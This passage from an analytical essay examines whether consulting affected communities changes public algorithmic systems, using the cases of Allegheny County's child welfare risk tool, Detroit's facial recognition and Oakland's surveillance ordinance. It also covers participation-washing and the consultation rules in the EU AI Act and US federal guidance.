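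Even when people have power over a design, the result may go unused. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Some researchers had moved to other universities, and some nonprofits had made the algorithms obsolete by changing how they collected data. One partnership broke down just before launch, although the nonprofit's chief executive had been very enthusiastic at the start. The nonprofits sometimes gained other things, such as funding or better records.

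### What the records keep

Pandey and Saxena think that consultation keeps failing because official records have no place for objections to a system itself. They call this a "legibility trap", drawing on the scholar James Scott's account of how states simplify society into categories they can administer. An agency can answer only for what it has written down, and it chooses the categories for its records before it consults anyone.

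Consulting affected people may not change a system if their objections don't fit the categories used to record them. Suppose a child welfare agency holds a meeting about a new risk score and sorts the comments under privacy, accuracy and staff training. A father asks the agency to keep his records secure, and it tightens its password rules. A mother says that the agency investigates families because they are poor. A clerk might file her comment under accuracy, as a request for better income data, or leave it out. The agency could then truthfully report that it had listened to both parents, and a longer report with the same three headings wouldn't help the mother.

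Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents, including tenders, evaluations, ordinances and annual reports, about three American cases. They noted who speaks in each document, how it describes the public's contributions and how it justifies decisions. They also compared the official documents with what community groups had said elsewhere, to see what the documents left out. In all three cases a public body wanted to use technology to judge or watch people, though none involved a language classifier.

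#### Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scores a family's risk when someone phones a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The county took more care than many agencies do. It held a competitive tender, commissioned an outside ethics review and later had both the process and the results evaluated. In a public FAQ, it described community engagement as a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project.

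According to the process evaluation, the people the county treated as stakeholders were its own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the 22 documents mentions families taking part. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. Pandey and Saxena say that families in workshops held by Brown and colleagues had objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the documents don't record this objection.

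The county defends the tool largely on accuracy. In the ethics review, Dare and Gambrill found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument available, and thought that failing to use it would raise serious ethical problems. This argument is limited but strong, because the county has to decide somehow which calls to investigate. A less accurate method leaves more children in danger, sends investigators to more families without good reason, or both. A mother who dislikes the score might be worse off if staff relied on their hunches.

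But accuracy measures how well a tool predicts its target, while the families objected to treating poverty as risk. If poor families are more likely to come to the agency's attention again, data about poverty will make the predictions more accurate without showing whether a family needs an investigation or help with the rent.

Pandey and Saxena also cite a 2022 analysis of how staff used the scores. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took reports further. Staff reduced the disparity to 9% by considering each family's wider situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. They could do this because they had the authority to disagree with the tool, and attending a meeting does not give people that authority.

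#### Detroit

Affected people took part much more visibly in Detroit. In 2017 the police department added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras, under a contract it had signed without public input or the city council's approval. Civil rights groups spent years opposing it, including at several council hearings. In September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

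Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty had condemned the surveillance itself as racist, but the council treated her view as one preference to weigh against others. Tate may also have understood Petty and disagreed. Victims of crime are affected people too, and a council that listens to both sides may still have to disappoint one of them. A politician's remarks at a vote can't settle which interpretation is right. Pandey and Saxena's source for the hearing is a news report by WDET, a local radio station, so some of what they attribute to the official record may reflect a journalist's choice of quotations.

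The campaign did change the rules for later systems. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology. However, the ordinance lets the police go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", and the police decide what those are. Petty predicted that they would use this exception repeatedly.

She also described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena think that repeatedly asking people to testify without ever properly answering them is itself harmful, because it wears down their ability to act politically. This harm would remain even if the technology worked well. One person's exhaustion is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it gives builders a reason not to consult people they don't intend to answer.

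#### Oakland

Oakland's rules grew out of a campaign against a surveillance centre at the city's port. In January 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission, and a later ordinance requires the commission to review any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. Before approving the technology, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected.

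Allegheny County decided for itself whom to consult, and nothing in its documents suggests that a bad meeting would have stopped the project. In Oakland, the police can't lawfully acquire the technology until the review has happened. Pandey and Saxena attribute the difference to four conditions:

- The power to refuse was already in law before any particular consultation began.
- The commission is independent of the police.
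- The police have to justify the technology, so residents don't have to prove that it is harmful.
- The city has to account for the technology's use every year.

They call this power a "binding no", but it belongs to the council. The commission can only recommend, so the law requires consultation but does not make its outcome binding.

The commission also depends on the police for information. The group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue such requests.

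A strong review process doesn't necessarily lead to less surveillance. In December 2025, Oakland's council voted 7–1 to keep using nearly 300 cameras that track vehicles, under a $2.25 million contract with the company Flock. According to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the city had not yet executed the contract in August 2026.

San Diego's council, by contrast, voted 7–0 in November 2026 to stop working with Flock, while a crowd showed its support. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) adds that public opposition had also ended a plan, which the city approved a decade ago, to put $30 million worth of cameras in streetlights. Himmelreich could fairly cite San Diego as an example of ordinary democracy, since residents pressured politicians they could vote out.

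#### What documents can't show

An institution's documents don't record everything it did. A developer might drop a variable after a conversation with a parent, and no report would mention it. Some contact with families did take place outside the documents on Allegheny. Vaithianathan, who led the writing of the 2017 report on developing the county's models, also co-authored Brown and colleagues' study of families' views. So at least one of the tool's developers had heard from people like these families, though that doesn't show that the families changed the tool.

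Pandey and Saxena studied documents because their claim is about records, and they support that part of it well. Their evidence on whether consultation changed the technology is weaker. They also picked cases that differed from one another, which helps explain how the trap works but not how common it is.

They say a single public AI system would prove them wrong if good design methods had given a community real control over it without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

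### Can consultation make things worse?

A consultation that doesn't improve a system may still make it look more acceptable. Arnstein warned in 1969 that if participants gain no power, those who already have it can claim to have considered every side. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing" and gives the example of cities that require workshops before approving building projects. Planners may hold the workshops to get approval and ignore what residents say.

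Sloane and colleagues also argue that consultation fits badly with the way technology companies grow. A company may pay for workshops while it develops a product, but it expects to sell the product in new places without paying for more workshops. It could design an abuse filter with commenters in one city, then sell it to newspapers around the world and claim to have consulted the community, even though most of the people the filter affected would belong to communities it had never consulted.

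*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example. British colonial governments in Africa ruled partly through local chiefs, which made their rule look like participation while the empire kept control. The paper argues that in AI, a company's panel can't replace democratic politics. Citizens have a right to hold lawmakers to account, whereas panel members have only as much influence as the company gives them.

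Some builders reply that a limited consultation is still better than none. One researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of people's time, but argued that getting closer to what they need is worthwhile even if the result is imperfect. The paper argues, however, that some participation is worse than none, for instance if it exploits participants or replaces something more meaningful. It recommends that builders specify how much say people will have in each project.

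Either side can be right, depending on whether the consultation makes the system more likely to go ahead. Suppose a city's staff wrongly refuse 60 welfare applicants a year. A new program would wrongly refuse 100, or 90 if claimants helped correct some of its mistakes. Without a consultation, there is a 50% chance that the city council adopts the program. A consultation reassures councillors and raises that chance to 90%.

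| | Without consultation | With consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the city adopts the program | 50% | 90% |
| Wrongful refusals if it does | 100 | 90 |
| Wrongful refusals if it doesn't | 60 | 60 |
| Expected wrongful refusals | 80 | 87 |

The claimants improved the program, but they also made the city more likely to replace a less harmful system with it. If the city were certain to adopt the program anyway, their help would spare 10 people a year. If the program made fewer mistakes than the staff, reassuring the councillors would do some good.

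A limited consultation is most clearly useful once the decision to go ahead is final, because it can no longer affect that decision. But *The Right to AI* observes that people often experience late consultation as tokenistic. While the decision is still open, officials can reduce the risk of falsely reassuring councillors by telling them what claimants asked for and which requests officials turned down.

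### Comparing systems built with and without consultation

The most direct test would be an experiment in which, say, 40 cities bought the same welfare program and researchers picked 20 at random to consult claimants before setting it up. The researchers could then compare the two groups' thresholds, wrongful refusals, successful appeals and the number of cities that gave the program up. None of these surveys and case studies makes such a comparison. Comparing cities that chose to consult claimants against cities that didn't wouldn't be enough, because officials who choose to consult may be more careful in other ways too.

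The closest evidence comes from individual projects. WeBuildAI's algorithm spread food donations more widely than the charity's staff had, but the researchers didn't compare it with one that engineers had designed alone.

After some groups rated the feminicide alerts poorly, the team responded by building separate models, which did better in early tests than the general one. This is good evidence that consulting people changed a classifier. But the activists were also its users, so the team would have failed if they had stopped using it. A commenter who dislikes an abuse filter can't switch it off, and the publisher may hardly notice if she leaves.

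Participants can have the most influence when they build the system themselves. Birhane and colleagues describe a group of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who organised themselves online to work on machine translation for African languages. They gathered the data, checked the translations and voted on their meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks, or standard tests, including ones for translating English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could still profit most from the work.

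They also think the main benefits of participation are hard to measure. People may gain skills, confidence and useful contacts, but slowly, and it is difficult to prove that a particular project was responsible. A simple comparison of costs and benefits can therefore make participation look wasteful. This is a fair warning, but it applies less to the narrower claim that consultation changes classifiers, because a builder can easily record a threshold, a set of categories or an error rate before and after a workshop.

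Builders could run a simple check without an experiment. They would publish their intended design before consulting anyone, then publish the final design with a list of the changes and the requests they had refused. The changes wouldn't prove that the consultation had an effect, since builders also change their minds for other reasons. But if nothing had changed, participants could at least ask why.

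### What the law requires

Oakland's ordinance makes consultation compulsory, but the European Union's AI Act mostly lets the organisations that use AI decide whether to consult. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how most kinds of high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use one. Lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness must do the same. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits, but not filtering a newspaper's comments.

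The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the harms they could suffer and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The article doesn't require the organisation to consult those groups. One of the Act's recitals, which help to interpret the law but don't create duties, suggests that organisations could involve the groups' representatives where appropriate. A welfare office could therefore complete the assessment without consulting any claimants.

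The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to seek feedback from users and the public, where appropriate, on AI systems with a high impact on people. Agencies are supposed to use the feedback when making decisions about those systems. This guidance replaced a 2024 version, under which agencies were to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. Both versions were written for federal agencies, so neither would require a county child welfare office or a city police department to consult anyone about its own system.

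Local laws sometimes fill this gap. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed a version of Oakland's surveillance law by 2021. Pandey and Saxena doubt that a legal duty to consult is enough, because an agency can satisfy it with the same selective records. They want lawmakers to make agencies prove that a system is justified, publish any demands not to use it, and pay for independent review by the community. An agency would also have to pass a review every year to keep using the system.
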